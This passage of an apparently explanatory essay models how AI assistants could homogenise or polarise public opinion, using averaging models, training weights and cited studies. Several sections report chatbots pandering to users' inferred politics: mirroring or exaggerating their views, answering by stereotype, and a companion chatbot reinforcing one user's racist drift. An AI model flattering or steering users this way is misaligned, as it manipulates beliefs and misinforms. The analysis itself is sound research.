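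The division at 0.81 and 0.19 in the table is unstable and depends on the mirrored starting points. If the second group starts at 0.25 instead of 0.2, both groups eventually go to 1. Xia and colleagues analysed the same model and found that agreement at 0.5 is unstable for any positive bias, while agreement at 0 or 1 is stable. A group that agrees on 0.55, with b = 0.1 and no weight on people's own opinions, passes 0.99 after 33 rounds, because everyone finds slightly more support than opposition and counts the support more heavily. Weak bias can therefore homogenise opinion at an extreme, and division is robust only when the bias is stronger.

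Not every model of confirmation bias produces lasting division. In *A Formal Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (Alvim, Amorim and colleagues, 2023), people discount a view in proportion to its distance from their own, so someone at 0.8 feels 40 per cent of the usual pull from someone at 0.2. As with the bias factors of Paz and colleagues, the pull is weaker but still towards the other person. Polarisation therefore disappears in a strongly connected network, where influence can travel from every person to every other, unless every person starts at either 0 or 1. It may last if influence runs only one way between some parts of the network. In the model of Dandekar and colleagues, by contrast, biased listeners can divide permanently because a contact's mixed opinion can push them away from that person.

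Dandekar and colleagues also examined three simplified recommender algorithms that suggest books based on what the user and others own. Two of them pick a random book that the user owns and suggest a similar one, which polarises only biased users. The third always suggests the single most relevant book, so someone who owns mostly books from one side gets another from that side. This polarises even users who accept books from both sides equally readily, so a system that adapts its output to users can polarise them even if they are not biased.

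### Do people move away from the other group?

Experiments support the idea that people listen more to their own group. In a method that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s, several actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant answers. Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues varied whether the actors belonged to the participant's group in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (1990). Participants who answered in public conformed 58 per cent of the time with an in-group and 8 per cent with an out-group, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a study of conformity among AI models. The figure in Asch's original work was about 32 per cent, which is only a rough baseline because it comes from separate experiments.

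The drop to 8 per cent shows that people may nearly ignore an out-group, but not that they oppose it, because a participant who ignores the actors gives the same correct answer as one who wants to contradict them. In another experiment, Abrams and colleagues drew attention to the differences between two subgroups in a discussion, and the subgroups' opinions converged less. A low cross-group weight could also explain this result without any opposition.

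*LLMs Trust Their Own* cites other studies, from 1996, 2008 and 2012, in which people did shift their attitudes, tastes or policy positions away from those they associated with an out-group. Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990) predicted in *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference* that a group facing a risk-taking out-group would shift towards caution, because its members conform to whatever sets their group apart.

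Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, criticise this line of work, including the study by Hogg and colleagues, because participants often heard from both groups at once. Suppose a left-wing participant at 0.6 hears 0.1 from the right and 0.9 from the left, then moves to 0.65. That could be a reaction against the right, but a weight of one-sixth on the left-wing speaker and none on the right-wing speaker would explain it equally well.

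Takács and colleagues therefore showed each participant the opinion of only one other person at a time. In the first experiment, 89 students in Groningen gave opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, saw another person's opinion on one of the issues, and answered again. Over 617 such exchanges, participants moved towards the other opinion roughly in proportion to its distance from their own, as averaging models assume. They moved away mainly when the two opinions were already close.

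The second experiment, with 100 students, tried to make participants dislike their partners. Some learned, for example, that their partner had betrayed them in a game or sent them a stigmatising message. After seeing the partner's opinion, 8.7 per cent moved away from it, compared with 7.4 per cent in the control condition, a difference well within chance. About a third moved towards it in both conditions. When partners then exchanged persuasive messages, opinions shifted much less than they had the first time. Takács and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that influence weights stay constant over repeated exchanges, which matters for anyone who asks an assistant the same kind of question every week.

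In a revised version of the out-group paper, Eger replies to a 2014 draft, objecting that the experiments deliberately left out group identity and that the laboratory may have suppressed the emotions that make people reject a disliked person's views. Takács and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The attempt to create dislike also had little effect, lowering the average rating of partners from 60 to 57 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The results therefore count against the idea that distance or mild dislike repels people, but the experiments did not test whether a left-wing user moves away from someone known to be right-wing.

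The evidence that people discount the other group is much stronger than the evidence that they oppose it. Even if some people do oppose it, the effect on the gap depends on the balance between following and opposing. In the disliking condition, participants moved towards their partner about four times as often as away. If weight across political groups divided in the same proportion, f would be 0.8, and with c = 0.1 the gap would shrink by 16 per cent a round, compared with 20 per cent without any opposition.

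## One assistant for everyone: the argument for homogenisation

Suppose the left-wing user, the right-wing user and everyone they know also consult one assistant, which gives all of them the same answer. Each person gives it a reliance of β and divides the remaining 1 − β among people as before. If a is the assistant's answer, the two-group calculation with in-group weighting becomes

new L = (1 − β) × [(1 − c)·L + c·R] + β·a

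new R = (1 − β) × [c·L + (1 − c)·R] + β·a

Subtracting the second line from the first removes a:

new gap = (1 − β)(1 − 2c) × old gap

The assistant therefore narrows the gap between groups whatever it answers, even when the groups never listen to each other (c = 0) and would otherwise stay apart forever. The same subtraction applies to any two people who rely on the assistant equally, so opinions within each group also become less varied.

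With anchoring, the lasting gap is λ / (1 − (1 − λ)(1 − β)(1 − 2c)) times the initial one. The table uses c = 0.01 and an initial gap of 0.6.

| Reliance β | Rounds to halve the gap, no anchoring | Lasting gap, anchoring λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no assistant) | 34 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.20 |

Some commentators have reached a similar conclusion without a formal model. According to Hvylya, the writer Dylan Matthews argues that language models push "people's senses of reality closer together", whereas social media drove them apart. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who calls language models "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts. In March 2026 the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested popular chatbots against tens of thousands of survey responses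 and found that all of them nudge people from extreme positions towards moderate, expert-aligned ones. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable", and Brady and Finkel reject the conclusion in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*.

The calculation assumes that everyone hears the same answer, but *AI Pandering* reports that chatbots adjust their answers to what they infer about a user's politics. If we suppose for now that they don't, the next question is where the common answer comes from.

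### An assistant that learns from its users

Acemoglu and colleagues model an assistant that learns its answer from the population it advises. As in Golub and Jackson's work on accuracy, each person starts from the truth plus a random error, and no further evidence arrives. In each round, three things happen:

- The assistant's developers collect a weighted average of people's current opinions. The training weights determine how much each person or group counts, and may be unequal because some groups post more online.
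- The assistant's new answer is ρ times its old answer plus 1 − ρ times that average. A low ρ means fast updating.
- Each person gives the assistant's current answer a weight of β and the people they listen to a weight of 1 − β.

The assistant's first answer is the training-weighted average of the starting opinions, so it knows nothing that people didn't already believe.

This is a DeGroot network with one extra member, the assistant, which influences the other members and is influenced by them. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that everyone reaches agreement if the human network is connected and aperiodic, ρ is strictly between 0 and 1, nobody relies wholly on the assistant and at least one person relies on it to some extent. People in such a network would have agreed without the assistant, so in the long run it changes only what they agree on.

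Acemoglu and colleagues judge the result by the learning gap, which is the difference between the final consensus and the plain average of everyone's starting estimates. The gap measures error, not the distance between groups. Since all the starting estimates are equally informative, their average is the best estimate anyone could form from them.

### The two islands with an assistant

In the earlier two-island example, the majority is twice the size of the minority, and links within a group are four times as likely as links across groups. Majority members give 8/9 of their weight to their own group and 1/9 to the minority, while minority members give 2/3 to their own group and 1/3 to the majority. The majority therefore has 0.75 of the influence on the consensus, more than its fair share of 0.667. If the majority starts at 1 and the minority at 0, the learning gap is 0.083.

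Now add an assistant with a reliance of 0.2 in both groups and ρ = 0.5. Theorem 1 in the paper gives the consensus for any network. With equal reliance, it is

consensus = (α + z·W) × starting opinions / (1 + sum of z)

z = (1 − ρ) × α × [I − (1 − β)·W]⁻¹

Here α is the row of training weights, W is the weight matrix and I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up the influence that travels through chains of listening before they reach the assistant. In the example it is

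| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Minority | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Each row sums to 5, which is 1/β.

Suppose the majority supplies most of the training data and has a training weight of 0.9. The calculation then runs:

1. Multiplying (0.9, 0.1) by the inverse gives (4.02, 0.98).
2. Multiplying by 1 − ρ = 0.5 gives z = (2.01, 0.49), which sums to 2.5.
3. The majority's part of z·W is 2.01 × 8/9 + 0.49 × 1/3 = 1.95.
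4. The majority's share of the consensus is (0.9 + 1.95) / 3.5 = 0.814.

The assistant raises the majority's share from 0.75 to 0.81, and the learning gap from 0.083 to 0.148. If the training weights instead match the population (2/3 and 1/3), z is (1.8, 0.7) and the majority's share is (0.667 + 1.833) / 3.5 = 0.714. The learning gap falls to 0.048.

Proportional training helps because each group then influences the other through the assistant as well as through conversation. Without the assistant, majority members give the minority a weight of 0.111. With it, they give the minority a weight of 0.156, which is 0.8 × 1/9 from conversation plus 0.2 × 1/3 through the assistant. The minority's weight on the majority also rises, from 0.333 to 0.4, but by a smaller proportion.

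For this network, the formula simplifies to a majority share of (3 + 3α)/7, where α is now the majority's training weight alone. The assistant reduces error for any training weight between 0.36 and 0.75, and removes it at 5/9. This weight is less than the majority's share of the population because the training has to offset the extra influence the majority already gets from its friendships.

### Correcting for the majority

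An engineer who knew the network could choose the right training weight, but that weight depends on how segregated the society is. The next table gives the majority's share of the consensus, again with a reliance of 0.2 and ρ = 0.5. The fair share is 0.67 throughout.

| How much likelier links are within groups | No assistant | Majority training weight 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
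| 4 times | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 40 times | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

Training that heavily favours the majority makes matters worse in every row, and most of all in the most segregated society. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this always happens when the training weight is above π²/(π² + 1), where π is the majority's size divided by the minority's. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, the threshold is 0.8, which is also the most influence that homophily alone could give the majority.

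Favouring the minority has a less consistent effect. With a training weight of 0.4 on the majority, the assistant introduces an error in the mixed society, which had none, reduces the error in the moderately segregated one, and overcorrects badly in the most segregated one. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever the majority's training weight is below one half and reliance is low enough. In a highly segregated society, the two groups talk too little to offset the assistant's bias towards the minority. The same correction could therefore help in one country and do harm in another.

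### Why fast updating is fragile

Proportional training does well in every row of the table, but the table assumes that both groups rely on the assistant equally. Suppose only minority members use it, in the society where links within groups are four times as likely as links between them. They give the majority more weight than before, while majority members give the minority no more weight than they did. The majority's share rises to 0.76, which is slightly worse than with no assistant.

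Slower updating solves this problem. At ρ = 0.95, the majority's share in the same case falls to 0.72. A slow assistant stays close to its first answer, which draws on opinions that people formed before they talked to one another, while a fast assistant follows opinions that friendships and its own earlier answers have already distorted. As ρ approaches 1, the consensus approaches the training-weighted average of the starting opinions, whatever the network looks like.

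The paper's main theorem generalises this to all plausible societies, meaning every level of homophily within a given range and every combination of reliance in the two groups. If ρ is above a threshold, some range of training weights reduces error in all of these societies at once, but no range does if ρ is below it. The proof shows that the threshold is at least 0.5.

The requirements conflict in a more segregated version of the example, where links within groups are 41 times as likely as links across them and ρ = 0.5. When almost no majority members use the assistant, it reduces error only if the majority's training weight is below 0.13. When majority members rely on it almost entirely and minority members hardly at all, the weight has to be above 0.89.

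This test is demanding because it includes societies in which one group takes nearly all its opinions from the assistant and the other ignores it. The theorem also requires the range of homophily to extend to very segregated networks. It therefore shows that no training weight is safe in every case when updating is fast, not that a fast assistant usually makes people more wrong. When reliance is known and equal across groups, as in the table, proportional training reduces error even at ρ = 0.5.

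In this model, no new evidence arrives after the first round, so slow updating also looks better than it would in a changing world. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a society whose circumstances keep shifting, where each person's assistant pulls them towards a record of their past values. In that model, an assistant that adapts slowly can hold people to values that no longer suit their situation.

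### Why local aggregators do better

Acemoglu and colleagues compare the single assistant with local aggregators, such as local newspapers or specialised AI models, each of which covers one topic. In this version there are two topics, and each of the two groups has first-hand information about a different one. Each local aggregator learns only from the group informed about its topic, and that group also relies on it more than the other group does.

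The two-island example also illustrates this. Suppose each local aggregator has a reliance of 0.2 in its own group and 0.1 in the other, with ρ = 0.5. The table shows how much of the final opinion on each topic comes from the people who know about it.

| | Topic the majority knows about | Topic the minority knows about |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| One assistant, proportional training | 0.71 | 0.29 |
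| Local aggregators | 0.84 | 0.49 |

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local aggregators always give better results on both topics than having no aggregator, and that replacing them with one assistant always gives worse results on at least one topic. The single assistant uses the same training weights for every subject, so it cannot favour whichever group, majority or minority, is informed on each one.

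The advantage depends on knowing who is informed. That is a reasonable assumption for the paper's examples, such as a local health system or labour market. In a political dispute, people often disagree about which group is better informed, and an aggregator that learned only from one side might be a partisan outlet.

### An assistant that rewrites what people hear

An assistant can also affect opinion without anyone asking for its views, by editing or explaining what people say to one another. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, add this to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. People average their starting opinion with their contacts' opinions as before, but each contact's opinion x reaches them as

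f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

The number ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and m is the share of the original opinion that it keeps. With m = 0.9 and ν = 0.7, the AI moves a post at 0.2 to 0.25 and a post at 0.8 to 0.79.

Putting f(x) into the Friedkin–Johnsen rule gives everyone what Tsirtsis and colleagues call an "invisible neighbor", with a fixed opinion ν and a weight of 1 − m. This is mathematically the same as an assistant that always answers ν, with reliance set to 1 − m, so the lasting gap is the one in the first table. When m = 0.9, it falls from 0.51 to 0.29, even though nobody has consulted the assistant about marijuana.

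Opinions settle at a unique equilibrium, and the average can move much further than a single edit would suggest. If everyone has the same anchoring, and each person's influence on others adds up to the same total, then

long-run shift in average opinion = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias

The one-off bias is the change in average opinion when the AI edits everyone's starting opinion once. For a population that averages 0.5, with m = 0.9 and ν = 0.7, it is 0.02. The bias compounds because each edited post influences readers, the AI then edits what those readers write, and so on. With λ = 0.1 the multiplier is 4.7, so the average eventually rises by 0.095. At λ = 0.3, where anchoring is stronger, the multiplier is only 1.9.

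Tsirtsis and colleagues also measured how real models edit text. They asked nine language models from five families to edit human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the author's voice and meaning. Text classifiers then scored the original and edited versions from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). When Google's gemma-3-12b-it improved posts on six topics, it shifted them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Other models mostly showed similar biases. A model's edits tended to lean the same way as its answers to direct questions, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.41. On atheism, models expressed favourable opinions but shifted posts towards "against".

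Tsirtsis and colleagues then estimated the transformation from these edits, dropped the assumption that it was linear, and simulated its effect on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users. When 60 per cent of users had the AI edit their posts, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when initial opinions were almost evenly balanced and the AI favoured the minority.

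These experiments are better evidence that an AI can move average opinion than that it narrows disagreement. If the AI raised every post by 0.05, the average would drift, but the gap would be the same as without the AI, at least until opinions reached the end of the scale. The AI narrows the gap only if m is below 1, which the linear version assumes.

An assistant's designers can also change which opinions it favours. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the chatbot Grok adds context to users' posts, and tested it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's claims supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. Most of the difference came from a single instruction in X's prompt to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that instruction, the bias was no longer statistically significant.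 The posts dated from 2016 and covered only abortion, so the result may not extend to other subjects.

### Rival assistants

People do not all use the same assistant. In Burn-Murdoch's analysis, as summarised by Hvylya, Grok steers conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steer them towards the centre-left. If right-wing users choose Grok and left-wing users choose GPT, the calculation can no longer include a single answer that everyone receives.

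Suppose two groups start at 0.8 and 0.2, and one assistant always answers 0.6 and another 0.4. Each group uses the assistant closer to its own view. With c = 0.01, a reliance of 0.1 and no anchoring, the gap between the groups falls quickly from 0.6 to 0.17 and then stops shrinking. For the first 62 rounds, the gap is smaller than it would be without assistants. After that it is larger, because people talking only to one another would have continued to converge. With anchoring of λ = 0.1, the lasting gap is 0.38, compared with 0.29 for one shared assistant and 0.51 for none. Rival assistants can therefore homogenise opinion if their answers are closer together than the groups' opinions would be without them.

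So the objection depends on how much assistants differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 language models on open-ended questions and found that different models often gave very similar responses. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much this shows. The original study reported that metaphors about time fell into two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In 750 new responses from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5 per cent and a weaver in only 13.6 per cent, along with many rarer comparisons.

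Their more general criticism is that answers to the same question resemble one another even when the ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 per cent of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's threshold for strong similarity. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same questions, and metaphors are weak evidence about politics. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar biases across model families, which is more relevant, though they didn't include Grok in that comparison.

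*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes that one product offer several personas with different perspectives, side by side. In an averaging model, if everyone sees the same personas and weighs them equally, the personas preserve no more diversity of opinion than a single answer at their average would. They would preserve disagreement only if users gave more weight to the personas they already agreed with.

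### Is agreement built into the model?

In models where everyone averages, agreement is hard to avoid, so a critic could call the homogenisation argument circular. Under the biased-assimilation rule of Dandekar and colleagues, one balanced answer can drive strongly biased people apart. If people ignore any view too far from their own, a moderate assistant may never influence those at the extremes.

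The argument only requires people on both sides to move part of the way towards the common answer, whether or not the formula is linear. Anchored people do this, though they never agree completely. In the simulations with estimated, non-linear transformations, some individual opinions never settled, but the average did. Whether real users move towards an assistant's answer has to be tested in experiments.

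Simulations that replace people with AI agents provide weaker support. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), 100 agents, all played by a small GPT model, repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised the agents' beliefs. In one run, the agents began in two camps and were tightly clustered around one view after 200 rounds. But language models may converge more readily than people. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) describes their convergence as "unnaturally strong" and reports that three assumptions of classical consensus models failed in all eight language models it tested.

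Qiu and colleagues also looked at real conversations with ChatGPT. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower, though in other cases it increased. This evidence is closer to the question, but a narrower range of concepts in messages to a chatbot need not mean a narrower range of political opinions.

The model's treatment of the assistant also has a problem. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), agents usually agreed, but the opinion they agreed on depended on the topic and the language model's biases, and hardly at all on their starting opinions. An assistant like that is more like a source with a fixed opinion than a weighted average of its users. This doesn't change the gap, because the common answer cancels in the subtraction, but it matters a great deal for what people end up believing.

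### A shared view and an accurate one

Suppose the true answer to a factual question is 0.5, the groups start at 0.8 and 0.2, and there is no anchoring. Without an assistant, they would eventually agree on 0.5. If they give any weight to an assistant that always answers 0.6, they will agree sooner, but on the wrong answer of 0.6.

A mistaken assistant can still improve accuracy at first. With c = 0.01 and a reliance of 0.1, the groups stand at 0.65 and 0.48 after ten rounds, compared with 0.75 and 0.25 without the assistant. Their average error is therefore 0.09 instead of 0.25. The assistant makes people less accurate only from round 55, about a year at one round a week. A study lasting a few months could correctly find that such an assistant improved accuracy and miss the lasting error.

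Qiu and colleagues show how an assistant can create an error that nobody started with. In their mathematical model, people keep receiving fresh evidence and would all find the truth without the assistant. The assistant pools its users' beliefs and reports the result, which each user treats as independent evidence. Users therefore count their own evidence twice, the assistant learns from their inflated confidence, and early mistakes become entrenched. This happens when the product of the number of users, the assistant's trust in each user and each user's trust in the assistant exceeds 1. With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough.

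That threshold looks easy to cross only because the assistant's trust in each user stays the same as the number of users grows. If the assistant instead divided a total trust of 1 among users, they would have to trust it more than themselves for the error to take hold. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less, and that fact-checking or abilities a model does not learn from humans could counteract the loop.

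Such abilities matter because the assistant in Acemoglu and colleagues' model can at best pool what its users already believe. An assistant that draws on scientific research can correct an error that both groups share, such as a mistaken belief about whether legalising marijuana increases teenage use. Homogenisation would then increase knowledge. But there may be no true answer for the consensus to approach on whether marijuana should be legal, so the learning gap has no clear meaning for that question. The training weights still determine how much each group's values count in the opinion everyone comes to share.

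## Different answers for different groups: the argument for polarisation

When everyone hears the same answer, it adds nothing to the gap between groups. If the assistant gives left-wing users one answer and right-wing users another, the difference between those answers may keep the groups apart or push them further apart.

Earlier models of group bias place the bias in the listener. Eger remarks in a footnote that listeners who oppose another group could be "correcting" out-group opinions before averaging them, possibly out of distrust. When an assistant's answers depend on the user's group, the difference comes from the speaker, so two users may trust the assistant equally, take its answers at face value and still hear different things.

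Some older models do let speakers adjust what they say. In *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds*, Eger separates true beliefs from stated ones, and people may shift their stated opinions towards or away from that of a reference group. In *An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions* (2018), pressure to conform moves stated opinions towards the group average. But in both models, each person states the same opinion to everyone in a given round.

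### A model of mirroring

The following model is an illustration and does not come from a published study. It takes the updating rule of Acemoglu and colleagues, with reliance β, and lets the answer vary by group:

answer to a group = (1 − m)·a0 + m·(the group's view)

Here a0 is the default position, the answer the assistant gives when it knows nothing about the user, and m is the degree of mirroring. On a scale from −1 to 1 with a0 = 0, a group at 0.6 hears 0 if m = 0, 0.3 if m = 0.5, 0.6 if m = 1 and 0.9 if m = 1.5. With a cross-group weight of c, one round gives

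new L = (1 − β) × [(1 − c)·L + c·R] + β × [(1 − m)·a0 + m·L]

new R = (1 − β) × [c·L + (1 − c)·R] + β × [(1 − m)·a0 + m·R]

Subtracting the second line from the first removes a0 but not m:

new gap = [(1 − β)(1 − 2c) + βm] × old gap

Suppose the groups start at ±0.6, with c = 0.1 and β = 0.2. Conversation alone moves them to ±0.48. Adding an assistant that answers 0 to everyone moves them to ±0.38, and adding one that repeats each group's view back to that group moves them to ±0.50. The last column of the table adds anchoring of λ = 0.2, which leaves a lasting gap of λ / (1 − (1 − λ) × multiplier) times the original.

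| Assistant | Gap multiplier | Rounds to halve the gap | Lasting gap with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 3.1 | 56% |
| m = 0 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 41% |
| m = 0.5 | 0.74 | 2.3 | 49% |
| m = 1 | 0.84 | 4.0 | 61% |
| m = 1.5 | 0.94 | 11 | 81% |
| m = 2 | 1.04 | never | 119% |

An assistant that goes halfway towards each group's view still brings the groups together faster than conversation alone. After a round of conversation, the views that the two groups hear from other people are 1 − 2c times as far apart as the groups were, while the assistant's answers are m times as far apart. Relying on the assistant replaces some of what people hear from each other with its answers, so mirroring slows agreement only when m is above 1 − 2c, which is 0.8 here. The amount of reliance affects the size of the effect but not its direction.

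The gap grows over time only if m exceeds 1 + 2c(1 − β)/β, which is 1.8 in the example. Both thresholds depend on how much the groups talk to each other.

| Cross-group weight c | Slower agreement if m is above | Growing gap if m is above (β = 0.2) | Growing gap if m is above (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.18 |

In a well-mixed society, an assistant that modestly mirrors each group's view slows agreement, but it widens the gap between groups only if it greatly exaggerates that view. In a segregated society, almost any assistant that stops short of repeating the group's view speeds up agreement, but one that slightly exaggerates it drives the groups apart.

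These thresholds assume that the assistant reduces every other source's influence by the same proportion. If users consult it instead of talking to their own side, the multiplier becomes 1 − 2c − β(1 − m), and exact mirroring (m = 1) changes nothing. If they consult it instead of talking to the other side, the multiplier becomes 1 − 2c + β(1 + m). Even giving everyone the same neutral answer then slows agreement, because that answer is closer to users' own view than the opinion it replaces. With c = 0.1, replacing half of the cross-group conversation with a neutral assistant raises the multiplier from 0.80 to 0.85. Which conversations the assistant replaces may therefore matter as much as how far it mirrors users.

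### Where the average goes

Adding the two update lines shows that the distance between the groups' midpoint and a0 is multiplied by 1 − β(1 − m) each round, so if m is below 1, the average opinion of the whole population drifts to the default position. With β = 0.2, the distance halves in under seven rounds at m = 0.5 and in 34 at m = 0.9. An assistant that mostly repeats what users think can therefore still move a whole population, slowly, towards the default its developers chose. Anchoring stops the drift partway. With λ = 0.2 and m = 0.5, the average ends up 29 per cent of the way to a0.

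When m is above 1, the average moves away from the default, though the gap between the groups still closes if m is below 1.8. For example, if groups start at 0.5 and −0.3, with m = 1.5 and a0 = 0, they are at 0.58 and 0.26 after 15 rounds. The right-wing group has changed sides because the average began slightly on the left-wing side of the default and the assistant kept exaggerating that lean. Moderate exaggeration therefore homogenises opinion away from the default, unless the two groups are evenly balanced around it.

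This behaviour follows from the formula for the answer. Of the weight β that users give the assistant, a share m goes back to their own group's view and the remaining 1 − m goes to the default answer. When m is below 1, mirroring can produce the same opinions as if users discounted the default answer, much as in-group weighting discounts an out-group neighbour. When m is above 1, the share on the default is negative and users move away from the default, as people do under out-group opposition.

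A system can learn to exaggerate its users' views without anyone intending it. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) models one reader and a news service. Each round, the service recommends an article that is either wholly for a position (1) or wholly against it (−1). *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) counts this among the first models of the whole loop between recommender and user. The reader's next opinion is a weighted average of their initial opinion, their current opinion and the article. They click more often on articles that agree with them, and the service usually recommends whichever position has drawn the higher share of clicks so far.

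Suppose the reader starts at 0.2 and gives the initial opinion and the article equal weight. If the service settles on favourable articles and shows them 95 per cent of the time, the average article is at 0.9 and the reader's opinion settles around 0.55. A reader who starts at −0.2 and gets mostly unfavourable articles settles around −0.55. If articles were chosen at random, the two would settle around 0.1 and −0.1. The readers in this model absorb every article without bias, so the division comes entirely from the recommendations. The recommendations also raise the first reader's click rate from 50 to about 75 per cent. Rossi and colleagues find that more randomness makes opinions less extreme but reduces clicks.

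Unlike this news service, an assistant can write a moderate answer, so m need not exceed 1. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* lists amplification among the forces that cause extreme polarisation in opinion models, and the thresholds above suggest that mirroring without amplification would not be enough to cause it.

### Fixed answers for each group

The assistant may not follow users' opinions at all. Suppose it always answers 0.5 to left-wing users and −0.5 to right-wing users, whatever they currently think. With c = 0.1 and β = 0.2,

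new gap = 0.64 × old gap + 0.2

and the gap settles at 0.2/0.36, or about 0.56. Groups that start at 0.6 and −0.6 move in to 0.28 and −0.28, while groups that start at 0.1 and −0.1 move out to the same two points. Without an assistant, both pairs would have agreed. A single product with two fixed answers therefore works like two rival assistants, and it needs no exaggeration to keep a division going indefinitely.

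The assistant polarises the population but homogenises opinion within each group. All left-wing users get the same answer, 0.5, so each round leaves their differences a fifth smaller than conversation alone would. After ten rounds, those differences are about a tenth of what they would otherwise have been.

A single answer for everyone can produce exactly the same numbers. Suppose the assistant tells all users 0.5. Left-wing users accept it, while right-wing users distrust the assistant and move towards the inverse, −0.5. The updates are

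new L = 0.8 × (0.9·L + 0.1·R) + 0.2 × 0.5

new R = 0.8 × (0.1·L + 0.9·R) + 0.2 × (−0.5)

These equations also describe the assistant with two fixed answers, so researchers could not tell the two situations apart by surveying opinions, however long they continued. They would have to look at what the assistant said to each group.

The remedies differ too, since giving everyone the same answer would end the division in the first case but do nothing in the second. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, raise a related worry about chatbots trained to be neutral on divisive issues. They knew of no evidence that neutral answers reduce polarisation and thought such answers might backfire, since partisans can respond to unwelcome information by arguing against it.

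The assistant might also answer one group and refuse the other. If refused users rely on conversation instead, the gap between the groups still narrows faster at first than it would without an assistant. If the groups again start at 0.6 and −0.6 and the assistant answers 0 to left-wing users only, the gap after one round is 0.86, compared with 0.96 without an assistant and 0.77 if it answers both groups. The refused group still hears the answer through left-wing acquaintances, and both groups end up at 0. From the twelfth round, however, the gap is slightly larger than without the assistant, because the left-wing group has moved close to 0 and the right-wing group is still catching up. This calculation leaves out any resentment at being refused.

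### Mirroring a person or a stereotype

So far every member of a group has received the same answer. An assistant that knows a user well could instead mirror that person's own opinion, and one that knows only the user's group might answer with a stereotype of what the group believes. The two approaches have different effects even when the mirroring is always exact.

The comparison assumes that, within social influence, each person gives a weight of 0.5 to their own current opinion, 0.4 to their group's average and 0.1 to the other group's average, with β = 0.2 as before.

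| What the assistant repeats | Gap between groups | Differences within a group, multiplied each round by |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no assistant) | Shrinks to 0 (× 0.80) | 0.5 |
| The user's own opinion | Shrinks to 0 (× 0.84) | 0.6 |
| The group's current average | Shrinks to 0 (× 0.84) | 0.4 |
| A fixed stereotype, 0.5 or −0.5 | Settles at 0.56 | 0.4 |

An assistant that mirrors each user's own opinions preserves variety across the whole population. This slows agreement between groups, but as people's opinions converge, so do the answers they get. If the assistant instead answers according to a fixed stereotype of the user's group, its answers don't change when the group's opinions do, so they pull most strongly on a group that has moved away from the stereotype.

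Stereotyping also shifts the opinions of untypical group members the most. For example, if a right-wing user supports legal marijuana at 0.4 and has friends who agree, an assistant that mirrors the user answers 0.4 and changes nothing. If the assistant instead answers −0.5 because the user seems right-wing, the user moves to 0.22 in a single round. Many users will be untypical in this way if the assistant infers political views from unrelated cues, particularly in countries where social and economic opinions hardly correlate.

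Language models may well produce caricatures when given a party label. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), language models played social media users with written personas, and the simulated network split almost completely by party. Deleting polarising statements from the models' private instructions, above all those about partisanship, moved the network towards integration. Editing only the public biographies that other models could see made little difference. This supports the claim about caricature only indirectly, because the models were told to act as partisans, not to answer partisan users.

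Mirroring an individual user is also dangerous when that person is already drifting towards extreme views. Leibo and colleagues discuss a man who reportedly began by trading racist memes with a friend to shock each other, and within six months had come to mean them and allegedly committed an act of violence. They point out that the friend could have been a companion chatbot that adapts to its one user's biases, and they expect such chatbots to be common because customers like them. Averaging cannot easily explain the man's change, though, because in an averaging model a person who hears only their own opinion never changes it.

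### Users who expect the slant

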